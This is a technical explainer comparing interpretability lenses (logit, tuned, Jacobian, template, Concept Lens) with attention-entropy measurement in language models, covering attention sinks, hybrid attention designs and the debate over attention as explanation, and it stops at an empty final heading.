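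An early answer from a tuned lens can therefore reflect only the type of prompt. A matched prompt can test this. If the same question about Neptune also gives "red" at depth 38 and changes to "blue" only at depth 70, the early "red" came from the type of prompt. If it gives "blue" from the start, the state already distinguishes the planets, and the Jacobian lens has failed to detect this.

This is relevant to the common words, such as "the", that dominate the early tuned-lens readouts of Gupta and colleagues. They trust these readouts partly because common tokens get about as much probability at each layer as in the final output, but a bias fitted to the model's average output would produce the same match. Their retraining test, which cut the influence of "the", is harder to explain with such a bias, though a bias fitted to other common words might still favour "the". The result from Claude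 may also not apply to smaller models. In GPT-2, the tuned lens is right 9.0% of the time after the first layer. Always giving the most common token would be right only about 5% of the time in English text, so the readout must use some information in the state.

### Recovering and changing intermediate steps

For a broader comparison, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which the model must compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. They counted a concept as recovered if it ranked among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results over many values of k.

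The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break and the next token carries little information about the concept. Because a concept could appear at any layer, this test shows that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps, but not that it finds them at the right depth.

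Two interventions tested whether the model uses the directions that the lenses identify. In the first, the researchers removed the part of the state along a lens's vector for the intermediate concept. On two-step questions, this changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much with the Jacobian lens's vector as with the vector from either of the other lenses. The test somewhat favours the Jacobian lens, because its vectors come from measuring which directions affect the output.

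The second intervention swapped two concepts. If a state has 5 units along the vector for "spider" and 1 along the vector for "ant", the swap gives it 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. This is a fairer test because neither vector stands for a number, so the model has to compute the new answer from the swapped concept. In all three sizes of Claude tested, swaps with Jacobian-lens vectors produced the answer implied by the new concept substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses' vectors.

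They still failed often. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, cites a test from the same paper in which swaps such as France for China should have changed the capital, language or continent that the model gave. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

### Replications on other models

In an informal replication on GPT-2 with 60 prompts not used for fitting, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token worse than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The token's median rank was in the thousands at early layers with the Jacobian lens, but never worse than 43 with the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its ranks at early layers about twentyfold, which suggests that a few very large states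 near the start of a text distort the average. Even then, the logit lens ranked the token better at every layer.

In the original paper, Gurnee and colleagues report that on Claude, too, the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution, and through most of the network it is worse than the uncorrected logit lens. They consider this desirable, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the steps leading to it. That doesn't explain why, at the one layer tested in the replication, the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens one to five places further ahead, where its averaging over later positions should have helped. However, neither of the replication's tests checked for unstated intermediate steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

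*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, reports a more favourable replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer and two colleagues fitted the lens on 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens of each because of their large size. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The scores for associations looked poor, but the reviewer counted them as a success because relevant words ranked far above others. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of errors in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

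On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Swapping the intermediate may have worked because the vectors for "France" and "Paris" are so closely related that swapping one country for another partly swaps the capitals too. This explanation is less likely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate was significantly more effective than swapping the answer at the layers where the model was probably still computing the answer. The reviewer suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy.

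The review also gives a different explanation for why the Jacobian lens outperforms the logit lens. In the paper's tests, versions that measure only the effect on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the gain seems to come from including later positions. If so, the Jacobian lens does better more because it picks up words the model may use later than because it corrects for drift. Gurnee and colleagues, however, describe the variants as fairly consistent.

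A similar pattern can appear in smaller models. *J-Space* tested the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" from layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, then ranked words such as "legs" and "claws" above it.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) finds that the better lens depends on the model. It tests language models that receive image patches through an adapter. It measures how often "dog" scores higher than "cat" on patches showing a dog, minus how often it does so on patches showing a cat, which removes any general preference for "dog". In one large model, the Jacobian lens distinguished dog patches from cat patches starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until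 about layer 45 it favoured "dog" even on the cat patches. In three Qwen models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens was weak and the logit lens did better in the late layers.

### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses score single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens shows up as a fragment at best. While Claude read a text about blackmail, the Jacobian lens's top entries were "black" and "ext". Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

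Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for dimensions that vary together. The resulting vector marks states where the model is about to produce the word. On the blackmail text, this lens gave "blackmail". On 126 two-step questions, it worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of any length, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on those longer than one token. But because the template lens is trained on what comes next, it sometimes gives the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

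The *oracle lens* uses one model to propose phrases for a state and another to convert each phrase into a vector, so it doesn't need a word list. Training rewards the first model for phrases whose vectors add up to nearly the same vector as the state. On the blackmail text, it proposed "personal leverage over him". The method requires training two extra models, and its phrases account for only 31% of the variation in the states.

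*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into phrases, given the prompt. It then places each phrase in a fixed, unrelated text, extracts a vector from the model's states there, and compares the vector with the original state. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" as an intermediate step towards "event horizon". At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

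Across 2,400 such prompts and five models, Concept Lens put the right phrase in the top ten at some layer for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from R-lens, another single-token lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%. The main difficulty is proposing the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens.

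The model could also be guessing a phrase from the prompt, so the comparison with the original state matters most when identifying the layer where a concept first appears. As with the single-token lenses, success at one layer doesn't establish that the concept first appeared there.

### Choosing a lens

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

- **When does the model's output become predictable?** Use the tuned lens, since training fits it to predict that output. This suits work on skipping layers, where a good guess is as useful as a finished computation.
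- **Which unstated steps lead to the answer?** Use the Jacobian lens, and confirm each step by swapping it for another. In the first third of Claude's layers its readouts are mostly noise, so the absence of a concept there means little.
- **Which of a few candidates leads in the late layers?** The logit lens is usually enough. It requires no fitting, and in Claude all three lenses agree in the last few layers.

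If two lenses put the onset at different layers, the honest result is both layers, each with the name of its lens.

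## Measuring attention entropy

All three lenses decode the residual stream. Attention entropy instead comes from the weights with which a head reads the text so far, so it needs neither an answer token nor the unembedding matrix. If a head at one query position gives the weight a(i) to position i, its Shannon entropy there is

H = −Σ a(i) log a(i)

A weight of zero contributes zero to H, but code has to handle this case separately because the logarithm of zero is undefined. H lies between 0 and log N, where N is the number of positions the head can attend to.

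The upper limit grows with the text. Even weights give 2.08 nats over 8 positions and 8.32 nats over 4,096, so a long prompt can have a higher entropy than a short one just because it is longer. Dividing by the limit removes this effect:

H_norm = H / log N

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in bits and nats. For the head that puts 0.96 of its attention on " France" and 0.01 on each of the four other tokens, it is 0.32 / 2.32 = 0.14. At the first position of a text, N is 1 and log N is 0, so normalised entropy is undefined.

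Normalising also changes what the number measures. A head that always splits its attention evenly between four tokens has a raw entropy of 1.39 nats however long the text is, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.67 with 8 visible positions to 0.17 with 4,096. Raw entropy better indicates how many positions a head uses (e^H gives an effective number, here 4), while normalised entropy shows how selective the head is relative to the number of positions it can see. With matched prompts of equal length, the two give the same comparison.

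*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports average raw entropy of 2.001 bits for the 12-layer GPT-2 and 2.094 bits for DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate it. Each average is equivalent to about four equally weighted positions. Both models processed the same texts, so text length can't explain the difference, but these figures aren't comparable with averages from longer texts. The difference also reversed when Faumi and Sumanathilaka paired each DistilGPT-2 layer with the GPT-2 layer at the same relative depth. In that comparison, the entropy of DistilGPT-2's heads was lower by an average of 0.007 bits.

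The choice of query position matters as much for attention entropy as it does for a logit lens. *Integral Transformer* (2025) uses the last token because it can attend to the most positions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) averages raw entropy over all query positions, which mixes tokens that can attend to only a few positions with tokens that can attend to thousands. To compare an entropy curve with a logit-lens curve, a researcher should measure both at the same position.

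### Getting the weights

Companies that host closed models don't return attention weights, so outside researchers can measure attention entropy only on models they can run themselves. Even then, the software usually doesn't keep the weights, because FlashAttention and similar fused kernels process attention in small blocks and never store the full matrix. According to NVIDIA, this kind of algorithm saves only the softmax normalisation factors, whose number grows linearly with the length of the text, and recalculates the attention when it is needed again during training.

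One solution is to switch to a slower implementation. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, which documents version 5.12 of the Transformers library, describes a basic implementation that builds the full matrix in memory. A researcher can select it by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or switch a loaded model to it with `set_attn_implementation()`. With `output_attentions=True`, the library then returns one array of post-softmax weights per layer, covering every head, query position and visible position. Under a faster backend, the same request can return a list of empty entries, so the output is worth checking before computing entropy.

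The other solution is to recompute the weights from the queries and keys. The released code in *modeling audio* does this for a speech model. Its flash-attention class can't return weights, so it logs a warning and calculates them separately. The recomputation has to include the model's position encoding, scaling and mask. A good test of the code is to multiply the recomputed weights by the values, which should reproduce the head's actual output.

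Memory is the main cost. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, such as Mistral-7B, a prompt of 4,096 tokens and two bytes per weight (16 bits), the totals are:

- **Every query position:** 32 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 34 GB.
- **The last position only:** 32 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 8 MB.

Doubling the prompt length quadruples the first total but only doubles the second. To compute the last position's entropy with little memory, one can run all the earlier tokens through a fast kernel, keep their keys and values, and then run the last token alone with the basic implementation. If entropies are needed for every position, the code can compute them one layer at a time, discarding each layer's weights before moving to the next. This takes about 1 GB at a time, and the entropies fill only 8 MB.

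### Attention sinks

Softmax weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) links this constraint to attention sinks, which are positions, usually the first token, that receive much of a head's attention regardless of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a sink adds almost the same vector to the head's output for every query position and input, so it works like a fixed bias.

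A sink lowers entropy even when the head isn't focused on anything particular in the text. Suppose a head attends over eight positions, with 0.9 of its attention on the first token and the other 0.1 spread evenly over the remaining seven. Its entropy is 0.52 nats, or 0.25 after normalisation, which suggests fairly concentrated attention. Removing the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the normalised entropy to 1.0, the maximum.

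Suppose a second head also gives 0.9 to the first token but puts the remaining 0.1 on " France". Its normalised entropy is 0.16 with the sink and 0 without it. The two heads have similar entropies when the sink is included, although one puts the rest of its attention on a single token and the other spreads it evenly over all seven.

If s is the sink's weight and H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, the total is

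H = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s) H_rest

When the sink's weight s is 0.9, only a tenth of H_rest counts toward the total entropy. If s drops to 0.5 while the other seven weights stay equal, normalised entropy rises from 0.25 to 0.80, although the head still doesn't distinguish between those seven tokens.

The same effect can change how entropy varies across layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that the share of GPT-2's attention on the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. Entropy would therefore tend to fall after the early layers even if the heads divided the rest of their attention the same way in every layer.

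Entropy computed without the sink can also mislead. If the sink has a weight of 0.999, the corrected entropy describes only how the head divides the remaining thousandth of its attention, so it is best to report entropy with and without the sink, along with the sink's weight. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this weight with a sink score, the average weight that the first token receives from all tokens in the sequence. Removing any one high-scoring head had little effect on MMLU accuracy, so a head whose low entropy comes from a sink may contribute very little.

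The first token isn't always the only sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. At layer 2, the residual stream vectors of the beginning-of-sequence token and the first newline were hundreds of times as long as the median token's, while later newlines had vectors of ordinary length. The first few dozen tokens also drew attention without holding content that the query needed. Removing only the first token would leave the other sinks in the entropy calculation. One can find them by looking for positions that keep a high weight across prompts with different content.

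### Models without ordinary attention weights

In many recent models, some or all layers lack the weights the formula assumes. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 model releases by attention design in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. None of the 6 releases from 2022–2023 were hybrids, which combine different kinds of attention, but 9 of the 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026 were. Of 11 leading open-weight models they compared in September 2026, only K2-Horizon used ordinary full attention in every layer.

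**Linear attention** merges all past tokens into a state of fixed size. The layer can no longer retrieve tokens individually, so it has no attention weights and no attention entropy. In Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3, three of every four layers use linear attention. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) converts ordinary Qwen3 models into hybrids, and its 8-billion-parameter version keeps full attention in 9 of 36 layers. An entropy curve for that model has only nine points, so it can only show which two points a change falls between. The logit lens still gives a value at all 36 layers, because every layer adds to the residual stream.

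The entropy formula doesn't apply to the few designs that produce **negative weights**, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. *Integral Transformer* reports that, on average, 41% of heads in DIFF Transformer and 50% in COG gave the first token a negative weight.

**Sliding windows** limit a layer's attention to the most recent tokens. In gpt-oss, layers alternate between a 128-token window and full attention, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At the end of a 4,096-token prompt, evenly spread attention has a raw entropy of 4.85 nats in a windowed layer and 8.32 in a full one, so raw entropy would rise and fall from layer to layer. Dividing every layer's entropy by log 4,096 would still leave the windowed layers at 0.58 and the full layers at 1. Each layer's entropy therefore has to be divided by the logarithm of its own number of visible positions.

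A window also keeps later tokens from attending to the first token once the text is longer than the window. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that the attention sink's strength in gpt-oss-20b rises and falls from layer to layer, and suggests that the alternating windows may be the cause.

**Sparse attention** first selects some of the past tokens and then usually applies softmax to those alone. The entropy measures only the second step. A layer that selects 100 tokens out of a million and weights them equally has a normalised entropy of 1 over the selected tokens, although it has excluded nearly all of the text.

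**Learned sinks** give a head somewhere to put its attention other than a token. Each head in gpt-oss has a learned number b in the denominator of its softmax:

a(i) = exp(x(i)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(x(j)))

Here x(i) is the score of position i before the softmax. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the learned sink's share without rescaling the rest. The visible weights therefore add up to less than 1, and a head can attend to almost nothing. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same mechanism.

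Suppose the learned sink takes 0.9 of the attention and seven visible tokens share the other 0.1 equally. Applying the entropy formula to the seven visible weights gives 0.42 nats, or 0.22 after dividing by log 7. This low value could be mistaken for concentrated attention, and it would fall towards zero as the head switched off. Counting the learned sink as an eighth position gives 0.25, and rescaling the visible weights gives 1.0, the same two figures as for the ordinary sink. Learned sinks don't replace ordinary ones. In gpt-oss-20b, some attention still collects on the first token, so a researcher may have to correct for both.

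### Averaging over heads

A layer has dozens of heads. To get one entropy value for the layer, one can either compute each head's entropy and average the results, or average the heads' weights and compute the entropy of that average. If one head puts all its weight on " France" and another puts all its weight on " capital", each has an entropy of 0, so the mean is 0. Their averaged weights are 0.5 on each token, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. With 32 heads each fixed on a different token, the two methods give 0 and 3.47 nats.

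The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the mean of the heads' entropies, and the gap measures how much the heads differ. A high value from averaged weights can therefore mean that every head spreads its attention widely or that the heads concentrate on different tokens. *Integral Transformer* averages the entropies, while the reinforcement-learning study described below averages the weights, so their figures for a layer aren't comparable.

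Both averages hide large differences between heads. In the Mistral-7B census, nearly half of the heads attended mainly to content far back in the text, and most of the others attended mainly to nearby positions. A third of the heads accounted for half of the attention that did not go to sinks. After sink removal, a plain average gives a head that puts 99% of its attention on the sink as much influence as one that puts 10% there. Weighting each head by its non-sink attention would correct this.

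Selecting heads beforehand is another option. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models a series of letters and asked which of two had appeared more often. To measure where the models attended when answering, they used only heads that had responded selectively to the letters in separate conversations, and rescaled those heads' attention weights to add up to 1 over the letters.

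### Four variants and a reinforcement-learning study

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) defines four versions of attention entropy. The last column applies them to the example with 0.9 of the attention on the first of eight tokens.

| Variant | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Entropy of all the weights | 0.52 nats |
| Normalised | Raw entropy divided by log N | 0.25 |
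| Top-k | Keep the k largest weights, rescale, take the entropy | 0.08 nats (k = 2) |
| Fixed-position | Keep the first K positions, rescale, take the entropy | 0.23 nats (K = 4) |

Top-k entropy ignores the many tiny attention weights, and fixed-position entropy uses the same number of positions however long the text is. Neither removes the attention sink, because the first token is always among the fixed positions and often has the largest weight. Li and colleagues set K to 256, and in a long response the first 256 positions cover the question and at most the start of the answer. The fixed-position version therefore leaves out most of the model's own reasoning.

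They used these measures to study reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions to maths problems and is rewarded for correct final answers. Within each response from Qwen3-8B-Base, they ranked the tokens by normalised entropy at layer 20. Training on only the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy was stable but reached lower scores than training on all tokens. Training on only the 20% with the highest entropy collapsed in five of eight runs, but the other three did unusually well on the hardest benchmark.

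Li and colleagues then trained on all tokens but gave low-entropy tokens more weight early in training and high-entropy tokens more weight later. This raised the average score on four maths benchmarks from 34.39 to 37.40 using entropy from layer 8, 37.15 using layer 20 and 37.35 using layer 31. Reversing the order at layer 20 still gave 36.85, so most of the average gain doesn't depend on the order.

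The choice of variant affected their finding about how far back tokens attend, so attention entropy is not a measure of distance. High-entropy tokens drew on more positions under every definition compared. But low-entropy tokens attended slightly further back than high-entropy ones under normalised entropy, and much less far back under raw entropy. Raw entropy tends to rise along a response as more positions become visible, so it partly sorts tokens by how late they come.

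Li and colleagues average the weights over heads and keep the sink, so a token in their data could also have high attention entropy because the heads disagree or because the sink gets less attention. High attention entropy does not usually mean that the next-token prediction is uncertain. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between attention entropy and the entropy of the next-token probabilities was only −0.19.

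## What attention entropy shows about an answer

There is little evidence that attention narrows at the resolution layer, where the model selects its answer, and several later experiments count against the idea. If attention did narrow there, attention entropy would be a convenient way to find that layer. The idea is intuitive because a shift from attention spread over many tokens to attention on one token resembles weighing options and then choosing.

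### A 2023 study of BERT

In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) made an early case for reading attention this way. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on ListOps, a task with nested operations on single digits. Solving [MAX 2 [MIN 7 4] 3], for example, requires reducing the inner bracket to 4 and then taking the largest of 2, 4 and 3. BERT reached 61.6% accuracy on the original task and 95.1% on an easier version they made.

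Attention maps suggested that the layers had different roles. In layer 6, numbers attended to the operator of their own bracket. In layer 10, the most attended tokens were usually the answers to the inner brackets, and the final answer received the most attention of all. Both layers had low entropy, which Ballout and colleagues took as a sign of greater certainty about which tokens mattered. Layer 12 also attended to the answer, but it attended to many irrelevant tokens as well.

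They then fine-tuned BERT with nearly everything frozen except one layer. On the easier task, training layer 10 gave 86.1% and training layer 12 gave 80.8%. On the original task, the figures were 54.5% and 52.8%, a difference that could be due to chance with about 2,000 test sequences.

The evidence that low entropy marks the selection of an answer is weak. The entropy plots cover three sequences, and in the two short ones the lowest value was at layer 6, where the heads were grouping numbers with their operators. The fine-tuning test compares only two layers, and layer 10 may do better simply because two more layers can process what it learns.

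In a third task, BERT named the winner of a tic-tac-toe game. It was right every time, but its attention maps highlighted the winning marks only when they formed a horizontal line. Ballout and colleagues acknowledge that for vertical and diagonal lines, the maps didn't show how the model had found the winner.

### What the weights leave out

Entropy measures how concentrated a head's attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it. In "The capital of France is", a head with a weight of 0.96 on " France" can have the same entropy as one with 0.96 on " of". Low entropy may also come from an attention sink.

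The weights themselves describe only half of what a head does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum over positions:

output = Σ a(i) f(x(i))

Here a(i) is the attention weight, x(i) is the vector at position i, and f(x(i)) is the vector the head would add to the residual stream if the weight were 1. A position with a large weight contributes little if f(x(i)) is short. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on a full stop, where f(x(i)) has length 0.1, and 0.1 on " France", where it has length 4. The full stop contributes a vector of length 0.09 and " France" one of length 0.4, even though " France" has only a ninth of the weight.

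Kobayashi and colleagues found that, on 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT gave large attention weights to punctuation and to [SEP], a marker that separates passages, but these tokens generally contributed little. For [SEP], the vector f tended to be shorter when the weight was larger (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. In one head, the length of f ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

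MLP blocks can also change the answer without any change in attention. Mann and colleagues measured the MLP's share of the update to the residual stream in three models that answer questions about images. At the layer where each model integrates the visual information, the share was 82% in LLaVA-1.5, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma. They also describe these figures as shares of the growth in the correct answer's margin, but the two shares can differ because a large update need not favour the correct answer.

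### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined whether attention explains a model's output. They studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and use one attention layer to combine the words' states into a prediction. They argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

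One test compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.44 on film reviews and −0.02 on one question-answering task.

"Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. The prediction often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found some that were almost completely different. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Shuffling did change the prediction a lot when the model had found diabetes in hospital notes, probably because a few words in those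 notes are decisive.

Shuffling attention weights among the words doesn't change the entropy, because entropy doesn't depend on which word gets which weight. In the diabetes notes, the original and shuffled weights led to very different predictions even though their entropy was the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to the rest of their argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

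Their own tests gave a mixed picture:

- **Equal weights.** They retrained the models with attention fixed to be equal on all words. On business and world news, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task can't show whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different random seeds.** Retraining from other starting points showed how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it already varied widely, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.
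- **Reusing the weights.** They gave the original model's attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes notes it scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, with no real loss in accuracy, though the attention patterns were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. On three of four datasets, the adversary's weights were much worse guides for the simpler network.

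Trained attention contains information about which words matter, but a model can make the same predictions with different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this is a problem for anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

Neither paper tested generative transformers, where the link between attention and output is looser. A transformer has many layers of heads, and by the middle layers the vector at a comma may contain information from the whole clause before it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the pre-softmax scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of four such models, which increased the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, the effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled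 out, and Llama-3.2-3B may have got slightly worse. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

Their entropy measurements are more directly relevant to finding the layer where a model resolves its answer. On ordinary Wikipedia text, mean attention entropy in the 24-layer OPT-1.3B fell steadily from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, it reached a minimum of 0.91 at layer 3 and then rose to 2.25 at layer 8. There was no question to answer, so these patterns come from the models themselves. A researcher who looks for the layer with the lowest entropy needs a control prompt to check whether that layer's entropy is low regardless of the text.

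Attention still helps explain an answer only through its causal role. For example, in experiments by Geva and colleagues, blocking attention to the subject's name reduced the probability of the answer. This effect depends on which position a head attends to, which entropy doesn't measure.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann and colleagues tested the related belief that a model is more likely to answer correctly when its attention to the image is focused. For 3,090 questions, they averaged each layer's attention to the image over heads and answer tokens. They then computed the entropy of this average and counted the separate regions that received the most attention. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions, both indistinguishable from zero.

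The table compares how well several signals tell correct answers from wrong ones on yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It gives each signal's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy and number of regions | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
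| Logit-lens margin of the correct answer | 0.722 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| Classifier trained on one layer's states | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The hidden states were the most informative measure in two of the three models. Unlike the other measures, the margin can be computed only if the correct answer is known. At the last layer, a positive margin means the model's top token is correct, so the margin should separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly. The margin's lower figures may be due to the layer used, or to competing forms of the same answer, such as "yes" and "Yes".

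The contrast with attention is also smaller than the first row suggests. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached 0.725, which matched the margin but was far below the classifier trained on hidden states. Attention therefore contained some information about correctness that entropy discarded. Accuracy also depended on the image patches that received the most attention. Hiding the top 30% of them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

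Removing neurons gave less conclusive results. In LLaVA, disabling the five neurons that mattered most to a classifier lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points on 200 questions, or four answers, while disabling five random neurons had no effect. In the other two models, disabling about half of a late layer's neurons lowered accuracy by at most 1 point.

Attention entropy could fail to predict correctness even if the claim about layers is true, since a model could narrow its attention just as sharply when it selects a wrong answer. The timing in LLaVA is better evidence against the claim. Its attention to the image narrowed abruptly at layer 2 and then hardly changed for about 28 layers, while the correct answer began to pull ahead under the logit lens only around layer 21. At the last layer, where the correct answer's lead was largest, attention widened again.

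Low attention entropy can accompany a wrong answer. When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, it focused its attention on a single region but answered "No", although the dog was wearing one. The correct token rose through the first ten layers, but the wrong one overtook it at layer 14.

Attention spread predicts correctness better in text models. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measured the spread of each head's attention as 1 − Σ a(i)², which is 0 when all the weight is on one token. They averaged this over heads and tokens and predicted that wider attention would mean more errors. Across five models and five datasets, the AUC was about 0.74. It was 0.80 to 0.82 in three Qwen3 models, which reason in writing before they answer, but only 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B, which does not. Length could explain part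 of this, as harder questions may lead to longer reasoning, and longer texts leave more room for attention to spread. Because the measure is averaged over all layers, it can't locate the layer where an answer appears.

### Both measures on GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

Faumi and Sumanathilaka applied attention entropy and the logit lens to the 12-layer GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, its six-layer imitation. Mean attention entropy was nearly the same in both models, and so was the average weight a head gave its most attended token (0.507 and 0.493). Under the logit lens, DistilGPT-2 predicted the next token better than GPT-2 did at the same relative depth, except at the last layer, where it reached 97% of GPT-2's accuracy.

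Two tasks showed a difference that did not appear in these averages. One used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in 35.2%, well below chance. The other used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1804 to the year 18", where the right continuation is a number above 04. Here DistilGPT-2 did almost as well as GPT-2, with 87.3% against 94.0%.

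The comparison is incomplete because the entropy and logit-lens averages come from children's stories, not from the two tasks. It does show that two models can have similar averages even when one has lost a whole ability. The individual heads are more informative. GPT-2 has heads that attend to the right name in the first task. Some DistilGPT-2 heads had attention patterns that correlated with theirs at up to 0.78, but none of them favoured the right name. In the second task, a DistilGPT-2 head in layer 4 (counting from 0) closely matched the GPT-2 head in layer 9 that attends to the starting year. Across five examples, the GPT-2 head's weight on the year's last two digits ranged from 0.08 to 0.87, so how strongly a head attends to the relevant token can vary widely.

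### Reading the two measures together

Every case in this table has several possible explanations, but the entropy and proxy-score curves can still be useful together if researchers run the right check for each combination.

| Proxy score | Attention entropy | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Falls | A head copies the answer from one position. Or attention moves to a sink while the MLP adds the answer. |
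| Jumps | Doesn't fall | The MLP works out the answer from information already present. Or a head switches from one token to another with equal focus. Or the answer was already there and only now becomes readable by the lens. |
| Doesn't jump | Falls | A head fetches a fact that later layers need. Or it fetches the answer in a form the lens can't decode. Or attention moves to a sink. |
| Doesn't jump | Doesn't fall | The work is happening at another position. Or the answer is already settled. Or attention and the MLP push the score in opposite directions. |

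LLaVA's layer 2 belongs in the third row, and most of its layers from about 21 onward belong in the second. A researcher who used the narrowing of attention at layer 2 to locate where the model resolves its answer would have placed it about 19 layers too early.

A layer can also land in the wrong row if the two curves are misaligned. The attention entropy in layer ℓ should be compared with the change in score from layer ℓ−1 to layer ℓ. Applying the lens to h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ), after the attention block and before the MLP, separates the effects of the two blocks. If the answer's score jumps only after the MLP output is added, that layer's attention did not produce the jump directly.

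### Better attention measures

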